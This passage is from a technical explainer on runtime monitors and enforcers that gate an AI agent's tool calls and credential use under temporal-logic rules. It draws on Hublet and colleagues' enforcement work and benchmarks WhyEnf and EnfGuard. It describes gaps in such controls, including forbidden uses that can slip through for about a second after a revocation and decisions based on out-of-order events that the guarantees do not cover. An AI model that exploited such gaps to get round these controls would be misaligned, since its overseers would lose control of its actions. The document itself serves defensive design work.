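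Failing closed doesn't solve the problem of late revocations, because an ordinary monitor that hasn't received a revocation still returns "permit" on time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which also describes a gate for tool calls, treats certain conditions as false when the information they need is missing. This is cautious for "k has an approval", but if "someone has revoked k" also counts as false when there is no record of a revocation, the gate allows the use.

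A monitor that can return "unknown" would show when information is missing. But checking Rule 2 requires knowing about every revocation up to the moment of use, and messages always take some time to arrive. A strict fail-closed gate would therefore refuse every use unless it had a lease or controlled revocations itself. A practical compromise is to release a call only if the revocation service has reported all revocations up to, say, one second ago. A forbidden use could still get through for about a second after a revocation.

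### Which rules can an enforcer guarantee?

Blocking calls is enough to enforce Rules 1 and 2 but not Rule 3. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, explain the difference by dividing events into those an enforcer can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. In the credential example, the enforcer can suppress a use and cause a release, but it should only observe approvals and revocations, since issuing its own approvals would defeat the purpose of Rule 1.

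*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, states that a rule of the form "A implies B" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. Under Rules 1 and 2, the enforcer has all the information it needs at the time of the use if no record is late. It suppresses any use that lacks a valid approval and allows the rest.

Under Rule 3, the enforcer can't tell at 107 whether a release will follow. If it could only block calls, it would have to refuse nearly every use, including those the agent would have followed with a release in time. An enforcer that can cause a release allows the use and stores an obligation to release k by 117. If no release has happened by 117, it causes one just before the clock passes 117. In the example log, a release at 117 would satisfy Rule 3 for all three uses.

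This could interrupt a call that is still using k, so the designer has to decide whether the rule should take priority over the call. A late record is less serious here. If the agent released k at 116 but the record has not arrived by 117, the enforcer orders a second release, which usually does no harm.

No program can determine for every MFOTL formula whether it is enforceable. Hublet and colleagues therefore define a fragment in which a type checker identifies which parts of a formula an enforcer can make true or false. They prove that their enforcement algorithm is sound for this fragment, meaning that the resulting behaviour always complies with the rule. For a smaller fragment, it is also transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant behaviour unchanged.

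An enforcer can guarantee some rules that no monitor can check, such as "every use is eventually followed by a release". It does so by choosing a deadline and causing the release itself, possibly earlier than the rule requires. Other rules can't be enforced this way. The enforcer in the case study couldn't guarantee a privacy rule that all collected data must eventually be used, because it could prevent data from being used but couldn't cause its use.

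*Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) studied enforcers that suppress and cause actions in real time. The related tool, EnfPoly, acts only in response to events, so it can't meet the deadline in Rule 3 when nothing else happens. Its successors, WhyEnf and EnfGuard, can also act between events. Hublet and colleagues tested both by replaying the log of a real application system at high speed. The policies included a consent rule like Rule 2 without the time limit, and a deletion rule like Rule 3 with 30 days in place of ten seconds:

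| Rule | WhyEnf: events per second | WhyEnf: longest delay | EnfGuard: events per second | EnfGuard: longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent not revoked | 101 | 30 ms | 1,619 | 2 ms |
| Deletion within 30 days | 3,238 | 1 ms | 3,238 | 2 ms |

These are the highest rates tested at which each tool kept up with the log. Both tools are fast enough for a rule measured in seconds, at least for a modest number of agents.

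The guarantees require that the enforcer receives events in the order the actions happen. If a revocation at 108 reaches the enforcer after a use at 109, the soundness theorem doesn't cover the decision to let that use through. The time between two clock ticks must also exceed the total time for the system to report and react, for a message to travel each way, and for the enforcer to decide. If the system needs 50 milliseconds, messages take 100 each way and the enforcer needs 100, the total is 350 milliseconds, well under a one-second tick. Developers also have to connect the enforcer correctly to the program, which *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, covers.
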